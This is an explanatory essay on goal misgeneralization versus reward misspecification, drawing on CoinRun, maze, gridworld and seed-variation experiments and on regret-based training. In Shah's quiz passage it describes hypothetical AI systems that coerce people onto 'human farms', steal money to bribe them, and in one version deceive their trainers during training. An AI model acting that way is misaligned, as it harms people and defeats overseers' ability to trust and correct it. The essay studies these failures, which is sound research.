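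The formula also seems to discard evidence of what the designer wants. A designer who writes "10 for touching the coin" has mentioned the coin, and most people would take this as a sign that she cares about coins. The formula ignores this sign because it assumes that designers choose between rewards only by the behaviour those rewards produce in training. The paper acknowledges that its model of how designers make mistakes is simple.

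The researchers tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot sampled candidate rewards from the distribution above and planned for the worst of them. It drove into lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching terrain readings in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors read as the target. This test resembles the coin and the wall more closely than the first one does.

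The method also worked when the robot had no indicator for lava and saw only 50 numbers for each square, though every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into familiar terrains. The method's main drawback is that a robot planning for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Still, the researchers prevented a "misspecification" by changing how the robot interpreted what Alice had supplied, without correcting the reward or adding lava to the training maps.

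### The pull-request quiz

In CoinRun, the reward function is code, so one can at least check what reward it would give in a new level. Often people provide the rewards instead. Shah's essay begins with a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers.

In the first scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the system receives a reward for each merge. The programmers judge usefulness correctly throughout training. In deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

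The second scenario is the same, except that the system noticed during training that it was being trained, and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while already planning the farms.

Most of the researchers classified the first scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the second as inner. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the second is clearly inner, the first should be either inner or ambiguous. Shah adds that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so they may be less confused when they have time to think. Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper had already presented a longer version of the story as goal misgeneralization. In that version, the system steals billions of dollars to bribe people into clicking "merge".

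Shah considers several ways to make the categories precise. One, which he calls objective-based, uses the ideal, design and revealed objectives from DeepMind's earlier essay. A failure is outer if the ideal and design objectives differ, and inner if the design and revealed objectives differ. But the design objective for the pull requests could be either how well the code does its job, as judged by a programmer, or the probability that a programmer merges it. The farms are an inner failure under the first reading and an outer failure under the second.

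These are $R_A$ and $R_B$ again, but here nobody wrote either down. The developers had people click a button, and both descriptions fit all the clicks in training. To choose between them, we have to say what reward the programmers *would have given* in a situation that never came up. A programmer at an ordinary desk would reject a useless print statement, while a captive on the farm merges it. One commenter replied that people often know what the reward would have been, since they can ask the human labellers. That is true, but they still have to decide which labellers to ask and under what conditions.

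Another commenter preferred to call the physical process of people clicking "merge" the reward function, which makes both scenarios failures of reward specification. Shah thinks CoinRun is clearly goal misgeneralization because everyone agrees on what reward its code would give in a new level. But a member of Langosco's team later conceded that, even for CoinRun, it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

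The problem also arises with real models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that few questions in its training were harmful, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training. If the labellers would have preferred the shoplifting advice, this was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

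### What makes feedback good

Shah's generalization-based way of sorting failures avoids most of these hypothetical questions. It counts a failure as outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and as inner if that feedback was good but the model still behaved badly in new situations. This is the feedback reading, and it gives the CoinRun agent the same verdict under $R_A$ and $R_B$.

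Under this definition, one no longer has to imagine new situations, but one still has to imagine *actions* that the model did not take in training and judge whether the programmers would have rewarded them. An example is a pull request that leaves out a requested feature because the feature would create a security hole. Shah also likes the definition's connection with remedies, since developers can address an outer failure, defined this way, by fixing the feedback.

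The verdict now depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, the programmers gave good feedback in both scenarios, and both failures are inner. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system chose them for the right reasons, the second scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the system wrote to trick them. The first scenario is ambiguous because its description doesn't include the system's reasons.

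Under the stricter definition, if the CoinRun agent was heading for the right-hand end all along, every reward it collected went to the right behaviour for the wrong reason. The feedback was therefore bad, which makes CoinRun a specification failure without any appeal to the choice of levels. The same would be true of any model that already had its proxy goal while it was being rewarded. But a function of states and actions cannot express this standard, because it scores only what the agent does. Designers would need a way to examine the agent's internal workings, and it seems harsh to say that they misspecified CoinRun by failing to reward something they could not observe.

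### How far a reward has to reach

Two years after his exchange with Wentworth, Richard Ngo set out several definitions in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). His first framing takes a policy that scored well in training and puts it in a different environment without further training. Four things can happen:

- It behaves incompetently, which is a failure of capability.
- It behaves competently and desirably, and is aligned.
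- It behaves competently but undesirably and earns a high reward, which is outer misalignment.
- It behaves competently but undesirably and earns a low reward, which is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization.

This is the reward reading, with one refinement. If training with $R_B$ had happened to produce an agent that goes for the coin, the agent would earn nothing in a level with the coin in the middle. Ngo still counts it as aligned, because it would be doing what its designers wanted.

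The framing works if the original reward still has a clear value in the new environment. Ngo thinks it often does when the environments are similar, as when a program trained to play Go against another program plays against a person. He worries more about policies that stay competent in very different environments, for instance after moving from a simulation to the real world. Even human evaluators may find several reasonable ways to extend the reward to such an environment, and the distinction between misspecification and goal misgeneralization becomes less clear. Ngo then defined the categories by what caused the misbehaviour instead.

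Chris Leong, another writer on alignment, traces the confusion to the difference between narrow and general AI. He imagines a question-answering system, rewarded for correct answers and penalized for incorrect ones, that kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. This looks like outer misalignment because a penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged it. But it also looks like inner misalignment, since the reward was fine for the task of answering questions and it seems odd to demand that it cover kidnapping. Leong thinks omitting the penalty would clearly be a gap in the reward if the system were meant to act on all human values. He proposes stating in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

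A reply, which Leong thought was probably better than his own explanation, said that "outer" and "inner" can name either two kinds of threat or the two halves of a safety plan. The threats are disasters caused by problematic rewards and those that would happen however good the rewards were. In a safety plan, the reward only has to lead to good outcomes when *the developers' particular AI* maximizes it as well as it can, given its abilities and how they use it. The reward for a question-answering system that cannot affect anything beyond its text window would not need a penalty for kidnapping, while the reward for a system that controls robots might. On this view, judging whether a reward function covers enough requires knowing which system will pursue it and where.

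### Silence and error

The main reply to the reduction claim relies on Shah and colleagues' distinction between underspecified and incorrect feedback. A specification can be incomplete without containing a mistake. In CoinRun, every training reward went to an agent that had touched the coin, so none was wrong, but the designers never specified whether they wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end of the level. In the Lego-stacking task, the feedback was incorrect because the designers' reward went to a robot that had merely flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

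On the reward reading, Alice's specification covers lava, because a reward function written as code returns a number for every input. That number can only be right or wrong, so her failure is a misspecification. No lava occurred in training, so on the objective and feedback readings her specification doesn't cover it, and her failure is an underspecification.

Sometimes even the reward function does not determine whether a behavior is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem. They say that this is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. A reward for reaching yellow lines does not determine which of the two objects is the better substitute, so the verdict depends on an intention that the designers expressed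 in neither the reward nor the levels.

What a designer leaves out can also be informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener can infer this only if the speaker had reason to mention the alternative. Alice had no reason to mention lava while designing for grass and dirt, so her robot should not take her silence as permission to drive over it.

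A defender of the reduction claim can answer that an incomplete specification is still defective. For example, a commenter on Shah's quiz argued that the rewards in both scenarios gave too little information to determine the goal, and that this was already an outer failure. This is a fair criticism of CoinRun, where the designers could easily have moved some coins. As a general rule, though, it is open to Ngo's objection to Wentworth that nobody can put every situation into training. It would make every specification defective, even for models that go on to behave well.

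*A misalignment taxonomy* lists five kinds of inner misalignment and two of outer. In the comments, the poster noted that any failure to generalize can be interpreted as a failure to specify. Wentworth accepted much the same conclusion for every case in which the optimizer succeeds. The poster took it as a reason to define the categories differently, by asking whether the objective departs from what the designers intended or the AI departs from the objective.

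An incomplete specification does not make failure certain either. Langosco and colleagues say the ambiguity in CoinRun makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable if the learner's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour. A learner with other biases might have gone for the coin after training on the same levels with the same rewards.

Of the cases discussed so far, only the Lego blocks get the same verdict on all three readings:

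| Case | Reward reading | Objective reading | Feedback reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with $R_A$ (coin) | Correct specification, goal misgeneralization | Specification failure by omission | Correct but underspecified feedback, goal misgeneralization |
| CoinRun with $R_B$ (right-hand end) | Misspecification | Specification failure by omission | Correct but underspecified feedback, goal misgeneralization |
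| Alice's robot and the lava | Misspecification | Specification failure by omission | Correct on grass and dirt, silent on lava |
| Lego stacking | Misspecification | Misspecification | Misspecification |
| Pull requests | Misspecification if the reward was for merged code, goal misgeneralization if it was for useful code | Specification failure by omission | Goal misgeneralization if only outputs matter; if reasons matter too, misspecification in the second scenario and unclear in the first |

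## Why the same reward and data can yield different goals

In CoinRun's original levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward. The reward function and the choice of levels therefore cannot explain why training produced the policy that runs right. The explanation has to involve the training algorithm and the network's architecture.

### The policies that fit

Training does not compare every possible policy and pick a winner. It starts with a network whose parameters are random and adjusts them in small steps until the reward levels off or the computing budget runs out. The result is rarely an exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training could return any policy whose score is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score $V^*$:

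$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\{\pi : V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ge V^*-\varepsilon\}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is the set $\Pi^*$ of optimal policies.

The near-optimal policies in this set, like the optimal ones, can do anything the network can represent in levels that never occur in training. A positive tolerance also lets them behave badly in some training levels. A CoinRun episode is worth at most 10 points, so a policy that behaves arbitrarily badly in a fraction $p$ of the training levels loses at most $10p$ on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an otherwise optimal policy can do anything in 1% of the training levels and still belong to the set.

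According to Shah and colleagues, the policy that training produces depends on inductive biases and random effects. An inductive bias is anything in the network or the training method that favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that rely on simpler features or that provide reward more often. For example, running right may be easier to learn than seeking coins because the agent does not need to recognize a coin. The random effects include the network's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Programmers usually control them with a random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in a run.

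### A few moved coins

Suppose the designers move the coin to a random place in a fraction $e$ of the training levels. Touching the coin is worth 10, and an agent that simply runs right bumps into a moved coin half the time. (These figures are assumed, and the calculation ignores discounting.) Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, the right-running agent loses on average

$$e\times\tfrac12\times 10=5e$$

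points per level.

| Share of levels with a moved coin | Average loss from running right | What is at fault by Wentworth's formal test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in training | 0 | The objective |
| 0.1% in training | 0.005 | The optimizer |
| 2% in training | 0.1 | The optimizer |
| 100% in deployment | 5 | |

In Wentworth's proof, a failure comes from the objective if the misbehaving policy is optimal in training, and from the optimizer otherwise. The right-running policy is optimal at $e=0$, but at any $e$ above zero a coin-seeking policy scores slightly higher. If the moved coins can appear in training everywhere they can appear in deployment, every optimal policy gets the coin wherever it is, so the objective is not at fault by this test.

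The agent, however, may hardly change. At $e=0.1\%$ it misses a coin in only one level out of 2,000. If the designers train only on 1,000 levels drawn from this distribution, there is a 37% chance that none of them has a moved coin. In that case the agent could receive the same rewards as it would at $e=0$ and end up with the same parameters. Yet if we apply the test to the distribution the levels came from, the agent's failure is due to its objective at $e=0$ and to its optimizer at $e=0.1\%$.

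We can avoid this abrupt switch by using $\Pi_\varepsilon$ instead of $\Pi^*$. The right-running policy then counts as good enough when $5e\le\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the objective is at fault until more than 1% of the levels have moved coins. But the right tolerance depends on how close a particular network and algorithm can get to the maximum in the time available, so we can't say whether the objective was adequate without knowing something about the optimizer.

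Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They scale rewards so that an episode is worth between 0 and 1. In some levels, a policy can be best for the proxy goal without being best for the intended goal. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest. So if those levels make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of training, some policy in $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pursues the proxy goal. The same policy does much worse in deployment if those levels are common there.

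The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy, and the researchers deliberately leave inductive bias out of it. The share of disambiguating cases does not, on its own, reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved CoinRun agents. But in Monster Gridworld, a game in which Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and dodge monsters, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though its training rewards contained enough information to show that shields were worth nothing in themselves.

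This is a problem for the reduction claim. If a specification fails only when a bad policy is exactly optimal, then moving the coin in one level out of a million turns a specification failure into an optimization failure. If a specification also fails when a bad policy is nearly optimal, then whether it has failed depends on the learner. A defender can say that the designers chose $e$ and set it too low. That is true and useful, but how high $e$ needs to be still depends on the learner.

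### One pipeline, many models

Researchers in supervised learning studied this kind of variation before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. This definition covers the network and the training procedure as well as the data.

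One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. In a population of $N$ people, of whom $S$ can still catch the disease, the number infected, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{S}{N}I-\frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. The early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For instance, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ days and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ days both give growth of 0.2 a day. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair of values and less than 5% under the second.

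D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure. The data were sound but not sufficient to determine the forecast.

They contrast this with what they call structural failure. Some photographs of skin lesions show surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Their judgment may have used information missing from the photograph, so a model needs the ink to make the best possible predictions in training. It then does badly on photographs without ink, and training it again would give the same result. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a model that generalizes well can score as highly as one that does not, and a second training run may produce a different model.

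The researchers tested for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly with different seeds, checking that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, and then giving them unusual inputs. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did better on ordinary images did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones.

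The language model BERT showed similar variation. The researchers trained copies of it to judge how similar two sentences were, and the copies' judgments had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. They then measured whether the copies treated "a doctor" as more similar to "a man" than to "a woman", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this association and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed. Some copies had picked up the stereotype much more strongly than others, even though they scored about the same on the ordinary test.

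Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using a different random seed each time. The share of words the model got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the same type, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The copy that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

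This experiment isolates the effect of the seed unusually well because all six copies started from identical parameters. The seed could change only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the order of the data. Most of the variation in the fairness measures remained after the researchers turned dropout off. They think the order of the data was probably the main cause, although they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware added up numbers. A larger and more varied training set reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The variation was greater with 460 hours of clean recordings than with 100, so adding more of the same kind of speech did not help.

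There is also some evidence that larger models vary less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to each next word or word fragment. The models' predictions diverged sharply early in training, and only the larger models' predictions later became more similar again. Predictions were also less reliably similar for infrequent words, so models that are similar on average may still differ in the unusual situations that matter for goal misgeneralization.

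### Colour, shape and the random seed

None of these models was an agent pursuing a goal. The clearest evidence that the seed can change an agent's goal comes from follow-up work on the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach yellow lines. That agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 test runs, excluding runs where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, so it seemed to pursue colour more than shape.

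Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this experiment. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent therefore often did not have two objects to choose between, so the 89% is weak evidence that it preferred colour.

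The researchers built a smaller maze in which both shapes were visible, trained 100 agents with different seeds, and tested each one in the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several that could navigate well showed no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem.

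The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those grids. The yellow gem also appears in both, but a pure green line appears only in the green grid, and the researchers think the agents that went for the green line were using that one. So some agents that seemed to prefer shape to colour had probably just learned to use a different colour grid.

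To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained about 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. The explanation also does not fit the finding that agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not say why this happened.

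Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who had trained a few agents and studied them carefully would probably not have discovered that the same procedure could produce such an agent.

In these experiments the seed determined the initial parameters and the mazes each agent trained on, so although the agents had the same reward function and training distribution, they did not have exactly the same training data. Someone who defines the specification as the feedback an agent received could therefore say that each agent had a slightly different specification. But every agent trained on yellow lines received all its rewards for reaching a yellow line, so its feedback didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered.

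It is hard to know how much the goals of today's largest models depend on the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat their experiment on such models. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest has 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems.

### Keys, chests and mixed goals

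Langosco and colleagues report that the proxy goals in their experiments appeared consistently across several random seeds, which suggests that the learner's inductive biases systematically favoured those goals.

Their Keys and Chests game shows why a learner might favour a particular proxy. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This delayed its reward, which lowered its score after discounting. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

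In this game the proxy never matched the reward exactly, because an agent that collected keys and ignored chests would have scored nothing. The agent therefore learned to visit chests as well. The researchers suggest that it came to value keys because collecting them was correlated with opening chests in training and happened more often. This bias differs in kind from the one in the coloured mazes, where an agent could find the goal equally well using either of two channels.

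The CoinRun agent contained two proxies at once. Its training method uses an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", whose estimates of expected reward help train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were high near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stayed there or turned back, but the agent's actor continued to the right in all 114 cases.

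So the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, in the same training run and on the same levels. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two had different inductive biases. This is good evidence that the reward and levels did not determine the goal by themselves, although the comparison is imperfect because the actor and critic have different jobs and learn from different signals.

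An agent may also have no single goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain which one an agent chose. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. If so, asking whether an agent learned "coin" or "right" may be too simple, since the answer could vary between levels.

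### Two kinds of ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has a closely related problem. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two reasons why behaviour might not reveal the reward, and Langosco and colleagues apply this distinction to goal misgeneralization.

Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions are different ways of writing the same preferences. If we multiply every reward by a positive number $c$, the value of every policy changes by the same factor:

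$$V^{cR}(\pi;\theta)=c\,V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that gets 5 points for the coin has the same best policies in every possible level as one that gets 10. No experiment could distinguish the two rewards using the agent's best behaviour, but there is no need to distinguish them, because the difference never changes which actions are best.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions whose optimal behaviour differs in another environment. For example, an observer can't tell whether the agent's behaviour fits $R_A$, the reward for reaching the coin, or $R_B$, the reward for reaching the right-hand end, until they move the coin and see where the agent goes.

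Goal misgeneralization resembles the experimental kind of ambiguity, except that the learner starts from the rewards instead of the behaviour. This resemblance counts in favour of the reduction claim. The ambiguity in CoinRun comes from the training levels, and the designers could have removed it by including levels that distinguish the possible goals.

### Cause and defect

To separate what the reduction claim gets right from what it gets wrong, write the goal that an agent ends up with as

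$$g=F(R,\Lambda^{\text{Train}},b,z)$$

where $b$ stands for the network and training method, with their inductive biases, and $z$ for the random seed. If only $R$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ mattered, training a second agent with a different seed would never change the goal. In the coloured mazes it did. The reward function and the training distribution are therefore not the whole cause of the goal an agent learns, at least in that environment. CoinRun provides weaker evidence for this, because its agents learned much the same proxy with every seed, and only the difference between the actor and the critic points to a separate role for the learner.

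A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the cause doesn't matter. A specification that allows both goals is defective whichever one the learner adopts, and in CoinRun the designers could easily have fixed the defect.

But the specification has the same gap when an agent learns the intended goal. Suppose two agents train with the same reward on the same distribution of levels, and one learns to seek coins while the other learns to run right. The gap explains why the second agent *could* go wrong, but not why it did and the first didn't. For prediction models, D'Amour and colleagues recommend steering pipelines towards suitable inductive biases, which they think is possible without worsening performance on ordinary data.

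The defender could also count the inductive biases as part of the specification, since the designers chose the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues themselves write that it may take more varied levels or a different inductive bias "to specify" the intended behaviour in new situations. But if the specification includes everything designers can choose, the term "specification failure" applies to every failure they could have prevented and no longer distinguishes among them.

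## Experiments that change the training situations and keep the reward

If the fault in CoinRun was the choice of levels, changing the levels but not the reward should correct the agent's goal. Researchers have tried this in several small games, and it generally works. However, the size of the change needed varies a lot between games, and in at least one game changing the learner also works.

### Moving some of the coins

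Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly in the training levels. They classed dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, which they measured on levels like those used in training. They classed reaching the end of the level without the coin as goal misgeneralization, which they measured on levels with randomly placed coins.

Agents trained with every coin at the end of the level did only somewhat better than the baseline, a policy blind to coins that still bumps into some of them. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. The researchers' standard training set has 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000. They tried nothing between zero and 2%, so the experiment does not show how few levels with randomly placed coins would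 have been enough.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They placed it at random within the last part of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. That range allows three positions (80%, 90% and 100% of the way along), so about two thirds of the training coins were short of the end, but none was in the first three quarters of the level. The result is an average over ten random seeds.

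This is hard to fit into the reduction claim. An agent that collected any coin in the last fifth of a level and ran past all the others would earn the full reward on these training levels. The objective therefore still fails Wentworth's test, which requires every top-scoring policy to behave well, even though the trained agents did what the designers wanted.

A defender can correctly reply that the new levels at least rule out the simple proxy of running right, which is presumably why they helped. But many bad policies would still score just as well, an enormous number of them, and the levels alone do not explain why training avoided those. The learner seems to have treated a coin halfway along as the same sort of thing as a coin near the end.

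### Cheese near the corner

A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16.

The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" no longer matched the reward exactly. The agents may have kept the proxy because they lost little by heading for the corner and then looking around, as long as the cheese was always nearby.

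Enlarging the region allows the cheese to be further from the corner and also places it away from the corner more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated these two effects in their own version of the maze by setting the share of levels with the cheese away from the corner independently of how far away it could be. Agents trained in the ordinary way did badly for every size of region, so a wider range of positions was not enough by itself.

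### Monsters and shields

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the training episodes. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, and then on apples.

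The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight through 100 episodes. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

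Some monsters almost always survive the first 25 steps, so short episodes gave the agents very little practice without monsters. But the agents did earn points for eating some apples in training and never earned any for collecting shields, so training included the information needed to distinguish "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters". The researchers also didn't stop training too soon, since every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off.

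The rewards did give some information about what shields were worth, but an agent that overvalued shields lost very little reward in 25 steps. It is therefore not quite right to say that the specification left the value of shields open. The 25-step agents also ended up somewhere between the two goals, which we would not expect if all that mattered was whether the rewards allowed the wrong goal.

### Choosing levels by regret

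In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a training method that looks for the disambiguating levels itself. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible value in a level and the value that the current policy gets there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. Ordinary training averages over a fixed distribution, so if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, the loss hardly shows. The alternative is to look for a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the distribution where it is largest:

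$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. One part of the training program, the adversary, picks levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary should keep picking levels with the cheese away from the corner.

The researchers prove that this works if both parts do their jobs well enough. Suppose the agent can see the whole level. Then some policy plays every level perfectly and has no regret on any distribution, so the minimum in the formula is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on whatever distribution the adversary might choose. The deployment distribution is one of these, which gives

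$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

It makes no difference how rare the disambiguating levels were to begin with. (If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee can be weaker, because some regret may be unavoidable.)

The proof holds even if nobody knows the proxy goal, but it assumes that the adversary can reach the disambiguating levels and that the reward is correct there. If the reward were $R_B$, which mistakenly rewards reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, an agent that ran past a coin in the middle would have no regret, so the adversary would have no reason to choose that level.

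To test the idea, the researchers built three games on 13-by-13 mazes. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner game. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in disambiguating ones. They varied the share of disambiguating training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the agents on 256 disambiguating levels.

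Under ordinary training, agents in the corner game and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were disambiguating. In the dish game, the threshold was about 1%. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the disambiguating ones, so incompetence alone does not explain their behavior.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. One of them keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, every regret-based method was robust when 1% of levels were disambiguating. The best version was ACCEL with exact regret values from a program that solved each maze. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was disambiguating.

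Exact regret values won't be available in more complicated tasks, and the results were worse without them. In place of the best possible score, the researchers used the best score the agent had ever achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom scored well by luck in levels with few chests, so this estimate could be much too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Even where regret-based training mostly worked, some agents had blind spots, individual squares where they failed to get the cheese.

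The adversary also cannot repeat a level that never appears. When the share of disambiguating levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could produce such levels, for instance by moving the cheese.

An adversary that looked for the levels with the lowest reward, instead of the highest regret, didn't work. In the corner game, it usually filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. No policy can get any reward in such mazes, so the agent learned nothing from them.

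In these results, "the training distribution" could mean either the generator of levels or the mix of levels the policy actually trained on. In each comparison, the designers supplied the same reward and generator, and the outcome depended on the training method. If the generator counts as the training distribution, they corrected the learner and left the specification unchanged. But the adversary also changed how often the policy trained on each kind of level, so a defender of the reduction claim can say that the training distribution did change. If so, the designers no longer chose it directly, because it depended on what the agent was getting wrong at each stage of training.

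### What a cure shows about the cause

When training on more varied levels removes a failure, we learn that the levels mattered, but a change to the learner might have removed it too. In the notation $g=F(R,\Lambda^{\text{Train}},b,z)$, experiments like the one with the moved coins vary $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and hold the reward and the learner fixed. Testing whether the learner matters requires holding the levels fixed and varying $b$ or $z$.

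Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something close to this in the dish game. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where some object is. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The extra grids added no information, but they made the dish more prominent, which the researchers wanted in order to get a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. When they used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of disambiguating levels. Adding more copies made it much less robust.

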